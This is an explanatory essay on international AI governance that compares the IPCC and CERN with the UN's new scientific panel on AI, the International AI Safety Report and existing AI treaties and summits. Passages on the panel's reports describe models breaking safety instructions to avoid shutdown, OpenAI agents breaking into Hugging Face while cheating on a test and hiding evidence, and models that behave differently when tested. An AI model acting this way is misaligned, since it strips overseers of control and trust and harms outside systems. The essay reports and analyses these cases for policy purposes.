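The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) produces scientific assessments, in which experts jointly review the evidence on behalf of governments. It cannot limit emissions or inspect power stations. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988, and it has 195 member governments. In 2023, Afina and Lewis wanted a similar body for AI rather than a nuclear-style inspectorate. The UN now has such a panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published its first two assessments in July and September 2026.

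### How the IPCC writes a report

In the mid-1980s some scientists were calling for a climate treaty. The American government was divided over a treaty and wanted officials, as well as scientists, to take part in any assessment. The IPCC's procedure reflects that compromise. Governments commission each report, agree on its outline and nominate authors, and the scientists then write it as volunteers. They review published research and do not carry out new studies.

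Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. According to the IPCC (2024), the authors answer every comment in writing, and the answers are later made public. The authors also state how sure they are of each main finding. "Very likely", for example, means a probability of at least 90%.

The latest complete set of reports, the sixth, came out between 2021 and 2023. Together, its three main volumes had almost 800 authors and drew nearly 200,000 comments. The volume on physical science cited more than 14,000 publications. A full cycle takes five to eight years.

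Governments accept the long chapters without discussing each line, but their delegates go through the summary for policymakers, which may run to about 40 pages, sentence by sentence with the authors until no government objects. A lead author of the 2019 report on land, writing in ECO Magazine, called the process gruelling. The organisers set aside five days and often need the reserve day as well, and Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* describes sessions that run through the night. The authors can reject wording that contradicts their chapters, so delegates can soften or drop a finding but cannot reverse it.

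### What approval buys and costs

A government that has approved the wording of an IPCC finding alongside 194 others cannot easily dismiss it later as an invention of activists. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order for the government to cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The judges relied heavily on IPCC findings. The government did not dispute the science, so the main question was whether it had a legal duty to act.

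Government approval makes the IPCC's findings awkward to deny, but governments can still refuse to welcome a report or leave the panel. In October 2018 governments agreed on the summary of a report about 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at a UN conference in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report and would only "note" it. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC.

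One drawback of government approval is that it can weaken the wording of the panel's summaries. During talks on the summary of the sixth assessment's final report, Finland wanted to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected, and the line did not appear, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*. In 2014 delegates removed charts from a summary that compared emissions from richer and poorer groups of countries. The material stayed in the longer documents, which far fewer officials read. Overall, though, governments add more than they delete, and in recent assessments the summaries grew by between 17% and 53% during government review and approval.

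Approval takes about a week, so writing and review take up most of the years in a cycle. Governments can cause longer delays by disagreeing over the timetable. At several meetings in 2024 and 2025, they failed to agree on when the next set of reports should appear.

Some of the IPCC's caution comes from the scientists. In 2007 they projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s, but left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica because they could not yet model it well. Their 2021 projections for 2100 ranged from 28 to 101 cm. Readers who took the upper figure from 2007 as a worst case were misled, although the scientists had stated the omission. A panel on AI faces the same temptation to leave out a danger because nobody can quantify it.

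### What the IPCC changed

The first assessment, in 1990, gave governments a common basis for negotiating the UN climate convention, which they adopted in 1992. The 2018 report had an unusually direct effect on policy. It found that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require the world to reach net zero carbon dioxide emissions around 2050. Britain wrote a net-zero target for that year into law in June 2019, and many other governments adopted similar targets.

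Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose by more than 60% between 1990 and 2024. The IPCC became steadily more certain over that period, so doubt about the science was not the main reason. In 1995 governments would accept only that the evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence on the climate, while in 2021 they approved the word "unequivocal". Governments had signed the ozone treaty when scientists were much less certain that CFCs were damaging the ozone layer, but CFCs were a small business and substitutes were expected. An assessment can show governments what a target requires, but it seems to do little to make an expensive target cheaper or more popular. The same would probably be true of limits on AI.

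### A panel for AI

A group of advisers to Guterres recommended creating the UN panel. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN members promised to do so, and the General Assembly established it on 26 August 2025. Guterres put forward 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. They come from 37 countries, with two members each from the United States, China and Germany, and serve for three years in a personal capacity. The panel elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

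The General Assembly appointed the members on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 countries did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, citing his links to a large state-owned bank. The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" new technologies.

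The panel cannot regulate anything, and its mandate rules out policy recommendations. The American objection makes more sense as a worry that the panel's work could lead to international rules on AI, as the IPCC's first report led to a treaty within two years. A government that opposes such rules has some reason to oppose an official account of the risks.

### The first report

The members first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. Ressa summarised it for reporters: "The pace is not slowing; the power is concentrating; and control is not guaranteed." She said the panel had included only findings with broad scientific agreement, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

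The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) cited research showing that the length of certain software tasks that AI agents can complete doubles every four to seven months. It also reported that private companies produced 91% of the notable models of 2025. Most governments, including many in rich countries, do not have the staff to assess frontier AI themselves.

The panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. In laboratory tests, models have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel also described an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who wait for solid evidence may get it too late to act.

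The panel acknowledged that it could not say whether time saved on individual tasks would make whole economies more productive. Its evidence on jobs was mixed. In the United States, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel had counted more than 40 kinds of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, but found little evidence on how well they work, so nobody designing a global AI agency can yet say which national rules are worth copying.

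### The brief on OpenAI's agents

On 21 September, the day of the Finnish-Norwegian Call, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, a short report on the break-in at Hugging Face. The panel worked from the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research, according to its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

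Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had come together outside a laboratory: an AI system with a goal its developers had not intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it to. The agents had set out to cheat on their test and hide the evidence. The panel concluded that OpenAI had neglected basic cybersecurity, which it can fix. The panel found it more worrying that current training methods may also lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. Making such agents more competent would not help, because they would pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

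The panel said that stopping these agents did not prove that people could control more capable ones, but it did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It also noted that no single company or country sees enough incidents to notice every pattern. This is a good argument for international incident reporting, which would be useful even if the more alarming reading of the attack is wrong.

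The AI panel reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options and recommended none of them. Press accounts went further. dpa-AFX presented the findings as a demand in its headline, *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

### No government approval

The IPCC's "panel" is made up of governments, and the scientists are authors who work for it. The AI panel is made up of scientists, who decide what goes into its reports. Their findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The members need to agree only broadly, and none has to endorse every point.

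This saves time and protects the text. If the panel had needed consensus among governments, the United States could have delayed the July report or stopped the September brief from naming an American company. The drawback is that no government has endorsed the findings. A minister can dismiss an unwelcome finding as the opinion of 40 people, which would be harder if the minister's own officials had approved the wording. For now the choice looks right, because a panel that needed unanimous consent would probably produce nothing while the United States, which has the most frontier AI companies, opposes its existence.

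Governments do not vouch for the panel's text, so its credibility depends more on the members' reputation and methods. At the appointment vote, Britain urged the panel to publish its rules for using evidence and handling disagreement. The panel has a much smaller team than the IPCC, and as of July its work had not yet gone through anything like the IPCC's open review. The members planned to consult outside experts more widely after the preliminary report. The next annual report is due in May 2027.

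Financial ties may also become a problem. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel has close ties to donors who financed companies it has assessed. This is one outlet's investigation, and a financial tie does not show that anyone changed a finding. The September brief was also critical of OpenAI. But the IPCC learned how much damage a lapse can do. A chapter in its 2007 report included the badly mistaken claim that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and the error dominated news about the IPCC after it surfaced in late 2009. An outside review followed, and in 2011 the IPCC adopted its first policy on conflicts of interest.

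### The International AI Safety Report

Another international group assessed AI for governments before the UN panel did. The countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026, with two short updates in between. More than 100 experts contributed to the second, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser, but the experts had full discretion over the content.

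| | IPCC | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate from | 195 member governments | UN General Assembly | Countries at the Bletchley summit |
| Writers | Hundreds of volunteer scientists | 40 appointed members | More than 100 experts |
| Final say on the text | Governments, for the summary | The members | The chair and experts |
| Main reports | Every five to eight years | Every year, plus briefs | About every year, plus updates |
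| Subject | Climate science, effects and responses | Benefits and risks of non-military AI | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage them |

The Safety Report covers the technical risks in more depth. The UN panel also covers subjects that matter more to many of the governments that voted for it, such as farming, children's safety and the thousands of languages that AI models handle badly. The UN panel can claim to speak to all 193 UN members, whereas the Safety Report grew out of an invitation-only summit.

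When the UN panel and the Safety Report agree, their findings are not two independent results, because Bengio leads both and the UN panel cited the Safety Report for some of its central points, including the evidence dilemma. This overlap is normal in a young field, but a mistake in one could easily pass into the other. The UN panel's outside reviewers will therefore be more useful if they include people who disagree with Bengio about the risks.

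### Can an assessment keep up?

The IPCC studies something that changes slowly. In 1990 its scientists estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C. Three decades of work narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C. Each report could improve on the last because the quantity being estimated stayed the same.

AI models change quickly. If the tasks that agents can complete double in length every four to seven months, they become three to eight times as long in a year. Over the eight years between the IPCC's last two volumes on physical science, the slower rate would make them more than 13,000 times as long. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but even an annual report will describe models that companies have since replaced. The UN panel also could not wait for journals to review every study, so it relied on many papers that had not been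 peer-reviewed and on companies' own publications.

To keep its findings current, the panel publishes briefs between the annual reports and revises them online. The September brief came out 67 days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and less than four weeks after METR's investigation. That is very fast for an official scientific body but too slow to help anyone respond to an attack, so governments would need another arrangement for emergencies.

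Access to evidence is a harder problem. Anyone with the right instruments can measure carbon dioxide. Exxon's scientists predicted global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, and the company's later public doubts did not stop university researchers from reaching the same conclusion. But outsiders cannot study an unreleased AI model without the developer's help. The AI panel noted that government experts mainly see the test results that companies choose to share, so assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". The panel could write about the July attack because OpenAI and Hugging Face had published accounts and OpenAI had let METR investigate, but it has no right to demand the logs of a future attack. After the brief, Guterres encouraged experts from AI companies and national testing institutes to work with the panel, though he could not compel them to.

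AI researchers also agree less than climate scientists on what to measure. Climate scientists may dispute the cause of a record temperature, but they all measure temperature in degrees. AI researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and these quickly become too easy. On FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Once most models score close to 100%, a test can no longer show which is better. Models may also have been trained on the answers. Some can detect when they are being tested and may behave differently.

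The panel described several partial remedies. Researchers can keep test questions private, test agents on changing tasks in realistic settings, examine a model's internal workings for signs of deception, and track how a system behaves after release. All of these cost more than simple question-and-answer tests, and examining a model's internal workings requires access that companies seldom give. The panel reviews existing research and does not run tests, so it depends on others to adopt these methods. Its mandate also excludes military AI, about which outside researchers have even less information.

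The UN's scientific panel on AI already exists to provide international scientific assessment, so governments that want a global AI agency do not need to found another body for that purpose. They could help the panel more by requiring developers to give it incident logs and unpublished test results, under secrecy rules like those chemical inspectors follow. The panel would still have no power over the companies, but its reports would depend less on what the companies choose to disclose.

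## CERN, the shared physics laboratory

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, does its own research, whereas the UN's panel on AI only reviews other people's. CERN's 25 member states share the cost of machines that none of them would pay for alone. "CERN for AI" is almost as common a slogan as "IAEA for AI", but people use it for projects ranging from a modest research institute to a world monopoly.

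### Why twelve countries built one laboratory

Particle physicists study what matter is made of by accelerating particles and smashing them together. Higher-energy collisions reveal more but require bigger, more expensive machines. After 1945 the best machines were in the United States, and many European physicists had moved there. In December 1949 the French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a joint European laboratory. The following June the American physicist Isidor Rabi won support for the idea at UNESCO, the UN body for science and culture.

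Eleven governments signed a preliminary agreement in February 1952. They gave themselves 18 months to draft a treaty and finished on time, according to CERN's *The convention is complete*. Britain joined them at the Paris conference that approved the text on 1 July 1953. Overheid.nl, a Dutch government website, also lists France, West Germany and communist Yugoslavia as participants. The treaty took effect on 29 September 1954, less than five years after de Broglie's proposal.

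Early plans for CERN included a nuclear reactor, but reactors had military and commercial uses that governments wanted to keep for themselves. The founders chose accelerators, which had no direct use of either kind. Six European countries later tried to develop nuclear power together through Euratom, founded in 1957, but several soon put most of their money into rival national reactors. This contrast is a bad sign for a shared AI laboratory, because AI is at least as useful to armies and companies as reactors were.

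CERN also took a long time to catch up with the United States. Its first large accelerator started running in 1959 and was briefly the most powerful in the world, but American laboratories made most of the major discoveries of the next decade. Work at CERN first won a Nobel Prize in 1984.

### How the members share control

CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) bars the organisation from military work and requires it to make its results generally available. Its staff may not take instructions from any government. Members pay in proportion to national income, and each has one vote in the governing Council.

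For 2026, CERN set Germany's share of contributions at 20.4%, or about 252 million Swiss francs, and Estonia's at 0.17%, or about 2 million. Germany pays about 120 times as much as Estonia for the same vote. The 13 smallest contributors are a majority of the members but together pay only 12.5% of the total.

CERN's large contributors have some protection against being outvoted. The budget needs two thirds of the votes cast. In June 2026 the Finance Committee, which advises the Council, could recommend the annual report only if a majority of states, together paying at least 51% of the contributions, voted for it. Germany, Britain, France and Italy pay 58%, so together they could have blocked it. An AI laboratory could copy these rules, though the United States would be unlikely to accept one vote among 25 if it paid most of the budget.

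CERN runs the accelerators, while large groups of universities design, help pay for and operate most of the experiments. CERN's *Annual Progress Report of the Organization for the seventy-first financial year 2025* (2026) counts 3,283 doctoral students on experiments at its main machine, the Large Hadron Collider. This arrangement gives scientists from small countries access to the best equipment in their field. It also lets separate groups check each other's results. In 2012, two groups independently found the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had predicted in 1964. A shared AI laboratory could have two teams test the same model without seeing each other's results.

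### The break with Russia

Soviet and later Russian scientists worked with CERN under formal agreements from 1967, through much of the Cold War. Before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes took part, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases* (2024). CERN suspended Russia's observer status two weeks after the invasion. In December 2023 the Council decided not to renew the cooperation agreement, which expired on 30 November 2024.

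About 500 scientists at Russian institutions then lost access, according to Chemistry World (2024). CERN continued to work with Russians employed elsewhere, and about 90 of those affected found posts in Europe or the United States. CERN also kept a separate agreement with an international nuclear institute at Dubna, near Moscow. The institute gets nearly 80% of its budget from Russia. Some physicists wanted to keep that link for the future. Others objected because the institute works with Russian organisations under Western sanctions for helping the military.

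CERN could withstand the break with Russia, which had been contributing 2.3 million francs a year to running the experiments and had promised equipment worth about 50 million. CERN's total spending in 2025 was 1.4 billion francs. An AI laboratory that depended on both the United States and China could not withstand losing either so easily. It would probably also face such a crisis sooner, because even in peacetime governments would worry about what the other side's scientists were learning.

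### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

Chatham House, a British policy institute, describes a public laboratory for AI safety research. It would have its own data centres and access to companies' models, and it would produce common tests, auditing tools and other things that companies have little commercial reason to provide. Researchers from countries with little computing power could use its machines. Ho and colleagues outlined a similar idea, the AI Safety Project, in 2023.

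When Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in February 2025 that Europe wanted to replicate CERN's success, she was announcing "gigafactories", very large data centres meant to help European companies and researchers develop their own AI. The plan differed so much from CERN that Switzerland, which hosts the laboratory, risked exclusion. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'* reports that a Commission spokeswoman described the reference to CERN as symbolic.

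The most radical version would give one international laboratory the sole right to build the most advanced AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes how this might work. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most valuable work better than people can. Member countries would forbid all other training runs above a set amount of compute and order cloud companies to block them. They would also track advanced chips and refuse to sell them to countries outside the agreement.

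MAGIC would start with models about as capable as the best of 2023 and try to make them provably safe. It would move on to more capable models only if it succeeded. *Taking control* (2023), a later proposal for MAGIC, adds that with a worldwide limit on compute, the consortium's scientists would not have to race anyone.

In 2024, Belfield suggested another arrangement, in which the United States, its allies and private companies would train frontier models together. He thought this partnership might be more legitimate and safer than separate projects run by companies or single states. He proposed starting with a pilot project, then making larger investments, and reaching agreements with adversaries only at the end. Until then, China would probably see the partnership as a rival bloc, so it would be more an alliance than a global agency.

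### MAGIC and its monopoly

Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN as a laboratory that controls a technology by concentrating it in one place, but that control is only practical. The United States and China are free to build a larger collider, and CERN has the most powerful one because they have not paid for a better one. MAGIC would have a legal monopoly, which states would have to enforce against companies that very much wanted to break it. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which failed, is a closer precedent because it proposed international ownership of atomic plants.

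The ban would also cover more than the slogan suggests. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed a limit of 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4, released in March 2023. At the chip speed assumed in the earlier example of an IAEA for AI, 1,000 chips would reach that limit in 29 days, so inspectors would have to watch more than the ten largest data centres to enforce it.

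Safety is the best argument for a monopoly. If careful methods make a model slower to build or less useful, a careful company will lose customers to a careless one, and only a rule that stops both from building such models solves the problem. But a single laboratory would have nobody outside it to notice its mistakes. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that centralising the work could slow safety research, and suggest an alternative network of fewer than ten laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction. A network would make mistakes easier to catch, but it would also give thieves more places to break into. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside whether governments could ever agree to the ban, which is the hardest part of the plan.

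### Europe's plans at the end of 2026

In July 2026 the European Commission started selecting groups to build up to seven AI gigafactories. It hopes for a total investment of more than 30 billion euros, including at least 20 billion from private investors, according to Tiền Phong's *7 siêu nhà máy AI trị giá hơn 30 tỷ euro khủng*. The Commission wants to contribute about 5 billion but can commit only about 1 billion from its current budget. The first sites should open in mid-2028. Private partners will pay all the running costs, so they will have to sell computing services. The governments will get computing time in proportion to their investment.

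A second European project looks more like CERN. On 2 December, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, the Netherlands, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit laboratory due to start work in 2027, according to Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży*. The French government puts the laboratory's initial resources at more than 1 billion euros. Private partners, including the American chip company AMD, would provide about 800 million of that over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help.

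The seven governments are also considering contributing 100 million hours of chip time a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously. The large training run in the earlier example, with 100,000 chips working for 145 days, would take almost 350 million chip-hours. If the chips were comparable, one such run would use the laboratory's entire supply for about three and a half years.

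Scientists at EFAI, a laboratory launched by seven European countries, are to work on new methods of learning, simulation, and models that predict how a physical scene will change after an action. Many investors consider such research too far from a product, as Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* explains, which gives governments a reason to share the cost. Macron described the wider programme announced that week as a race that Europe could win, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) refers to "sovereign" AI research. More states can join the laboratory, but its founders mainly want Europe to depend less on others, and it would have no authority over any AI developer.

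### CERN's budget and the companies' spending

CERN spent 1.4 billion Swiss francs in 2025, or about $1.6 billion at the exchange rate Physics Today used in 2024. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. That is about 440 times CERN's yearly spending, and Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans.

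The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the companies also build data centres to serve paying customers. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent, the single training run of almost 350 million chip-hours would cost about $700 million, less than half of CERN's annual budget. But a frontier laboratory would also have to pay for experiments, failed runs and staff, and then for a larger run the next year. Belfield estimated that the biggest run of 2030 might require hundreds of billions of dollars in total investment, and $100 billion is about 60 years of CERN's budget.

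Equipment also stays useful for longer in physics than in AI. The Large Hadron Collider has produced results since 2010 and will continue after an upgrade, whereas AI chips fall behind within a few years. However, Chatham House points out that a data centre can start small and add chips, while a collider is useless until it is finished. Governments could therefore start a shared AI laboratory much faster than a physics one, but they would have to keep buying new chips to stay near the frontier.

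### Secrets and rivals

CERN can publish everything because its results endanger nobody. A laboratory that trained frontier models would have to guard their weights, since a thief could copy them and remove the safety measures. According to Belfield, no AI company in 2024 had reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. That level should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, but companies would need the fourth or fifth to resist attacks by a state.

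Security of that kind is hard to combine with a staff from dozens of countries. MAGIC's scientists would work in separate groups cut off from the internet, accept monitoring of their private lives, and face prison for leaks. Most member states would join the ban and share the benefits without seeing the most sensitive research. This might keep the models safe, but smaller countries would lose the main attraction of CERN, which is that their scientists can take part in the work. They would also find it hard to check that the countries running MAGIC were not using its models for their own purposes.

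Openness also raises problems for smaller projects. Hausenloy and colleagues note that a method invented for safety, which gets the same ability out of a smaller model, could make the largest models much more powerful if others applied it to them. The European laboratory's founders favour open science but have not decided the terms on which it will publish its models. They also want its research to lead to new companies, which may have commercial reasons for secrecy.

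CERN also has no private competitors. No company makes money by colliding protons, so a physicist who wants to use the most powerful collider has to go to Geneva. In 2025 more than 21,000 people applied for staff posts at CERN, and it hired 218. In AI, private companies have the best equipment and pay far more than a public laboratory could. CERN itself agreed in October 2026 to develop an AI model for physics with the French AI company Mistral, according to CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare, a new AI model*.

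### Sharing safety research

A laboratory that studies safety and does not train frontier models would face much smaller difficulties over money and secrecy. Chatham House notes that some useful work, such as research into how a model's internal computations produce its answers, may not need the newest models. Researchers can do some of it on models whose weights anyone can download, and they could publish most of their results.

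It would also be affordable. Suppose a laboratory ran 5,000 chips all year at $2 an hour each and employed 500 researchers at an average cost of $500,000. It would spend about $88 million on computing and $250 million on staff, which together come to roughly a fifth of CERN's budget. At that pay it would still lose some of the best people to companies, but it could offer them public research and freedom from commercial pressure. Sharing the cost would be justified because a good test for deceptive behaviour is useful to every country.

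Studying older and smaller models will not reveal every danger. OpenAI's agents formed their unauthorised network during a very large internal test, which a public laboratory might never have run. Chatham House also warns that safety researchers who leave the companies may see less of the work done there. A shared laboratory would therefore need access to unreleased models, and like the UN panel it would depend on the companies' goodwill. CERN's founders never had to negotiate for access because they owned the machines their scientists wanted to use. The national AI safety institutes already test some company models, and a shared laboratory could give them better methods without taking over their work.

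## International bodies and agreements on AI so far

Governments have been making agreements about AI since 2019, but most are statements of principle and few are binding. One treaty covers AI in general, with large exemptions, and diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade trying to write another on autonomous weapons.

### Shared principles

In May 2019 the members of the OECD and six other countries adopted AI Principles under which people who build or run AI systems should respect human rights, keep the systems secure, explain how they work and answer for the results. The G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed a version a month later. Governments face no penalty for ignoring the principles. The OECD's definition of an AI system has probably had more effect than the principles themselves, because the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's treaty both use a version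 of it, which makes their rules easier to compare.

In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that it was the most widely accepted of the hundreds of sets of AI principles. Wide acceptance is weak evidence of commitment, since China accepted a text that rules out using AI for mass surveillance.

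In 2018, Canada and France proposed a permanent panel on AI modelled on the IPCC. The United States stayed out at first because it feared that the panel would lead to regulation. It joined in 2020, when Michael Kratsios, then the government's chief technology officer, presented membership as a way to counter China. The panel started that June as the Global Partnership on AI, with 15 members. Its experts wrote reports on subjects such as jobs and data, but it has never had authority over companies. When it merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024, it had 44 members, not including China.

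The G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, and since 2025 the OECD has published companies' own accounts of how they follow it. Nobody checks these accounts. The OECD also compiles a database of AI incidents from news reports. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, use this data to count a rise from about 400 incidents to over 7,900 between 2019 and 2024. Part of the rise must be due to journalists writing more about AI, and the database misses incidents that companies keep out of the news.

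### Four summits

| Summit | Who signed the main text | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No major AI power |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including China and India | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Almost 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | No major AI power |

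The signatories at Bletchley agreed that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. A smaller group of governments, which did not include China, also agreed with leading companies that governments should help test models before release.

At the Seoul summit, 16 companies, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to define which risks they would consider intolerable and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. No later summit produced a more demanding promise. But each company sets its own limits and decides whether it has reached them, and several missed the deadline for publishing those limits.

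The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris summit declaration for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could kill a promising industry. The British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

The New Delhi declaration was mostly about access to AI, skills and economic benefits, and it left safety to voluntary measures. It had three times as many signatories as the Bletchley declaration, largely because the text contained less to object to. The American government could sign it without changing any policy. At the same summit Kratsios, by then President Trump's science adviser, said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

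### The safety institutes and their joint tests

Britain and the United States announced national AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other countries followed. In November 2024 the institutes of Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States formed a network with the European Commission's AI office. Institutes usually test a company's unreleased models only if the company agrees, and joining the network gave them no new powers.

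Before the launch, staff from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same Meta model for general knowledge, invented answers and ability in several languages. They found that small differences in method could change the results. In early 2025 the network tested two other models in ten languages and found that the safeguards worked slightly less well in other languages than in English. In a third exercise, testers checked whether AI agents would leak private data, help with fraud or carry out hacking tasks.

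This work is slow and technical, but a regulator in Nairobi cannot rely on a British test result without knowing how much the tester's choices affected the score.

Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in December the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Dropping the word "safety" probably helped keep the Trump administration involved, and the joint testing continued. China is not a member, but Zeng and colleagues, many of whom work for Chinese institutions, list the network among recent efforts to build a global system.

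### A treaty with large exemptions

In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. The United States, then under President Biden, signed on the first day, along with Britain, Israel and the European Union. Canada, Japan and Switzerland signed in 2025.

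Members promise to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For example, they must assess the risks of AI systems and give people a way to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights. These duties apply fully to public authorities and to companies working for them. For other companies, each government can either apply the treaty's rules or take its own measures. The United States pressed for this choice during the negotiations.

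Members do not have to apply the treaty to national security, and it does not cover defence. It also exempts research on systems not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of this kind, and it is debatable whether an attack on a company's servers interferes with anyone's human rights.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from the Council's member states. A year after it opened for signature, nobody had ratified it. Governments had little reason to hurry because, unlike the chemical weapons treaty, it doesn't restrict trade with countries that stay out, and its members only report to one another.

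### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. The person who switches it on may not know what it will hit, when or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Many military drones are not autonomous, because a human operator still makes these decisions. Some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

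In 2013 a UN human rights investigator, Christof Heyns, warned that autonomous weapons might attack civilians in breach of the laws of war. The following year, diplomats began discussing them under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty bans or restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, with a separate protocol for each kind of weapon. A formal group of government experts started work in 2017 and agreed on 11 non-binding principles in 2019. By November 2026 it had also agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether they should be binding.

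The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 can block a proposal. Before the review conference in Geneva that month, Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. If all of them belonged to the convention, they made up about 78% of its members. That was not enough in Geneva, though it could have been under the Montreal Protocol's two-thirds rule for adjustments.

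Accounts differ on who was responsible. Khaama Press, drawing on Reuters, names the United States, Russia and Israel as the main opponents. Russia did the most to obstruct the talks, and its objections to the rules of procedure led to the cancellation of several formal meetings early in the week, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Diplomats quoted by The Guardian accused Russia of bad faith but said the Americans had looked for a compromise.

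The Guardian's report, summarised in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, also says that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement. Yet it describes European and NATO countries, along with China and Iran, as supporting a new protocol or being open to one. Both may be true, since a country can be open to a protocol some day without agreeing to negotiate one now. China also risked little by sounding willing, since Russia was certain to object.

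On 21 November, the conference gave the experts two more years to write an instrument, again by consensus, and to recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Guterres had wanted a binding treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The decision is a modest advance because members had never before agreed to draft an instrument, but any of them can still block the result in 2028.

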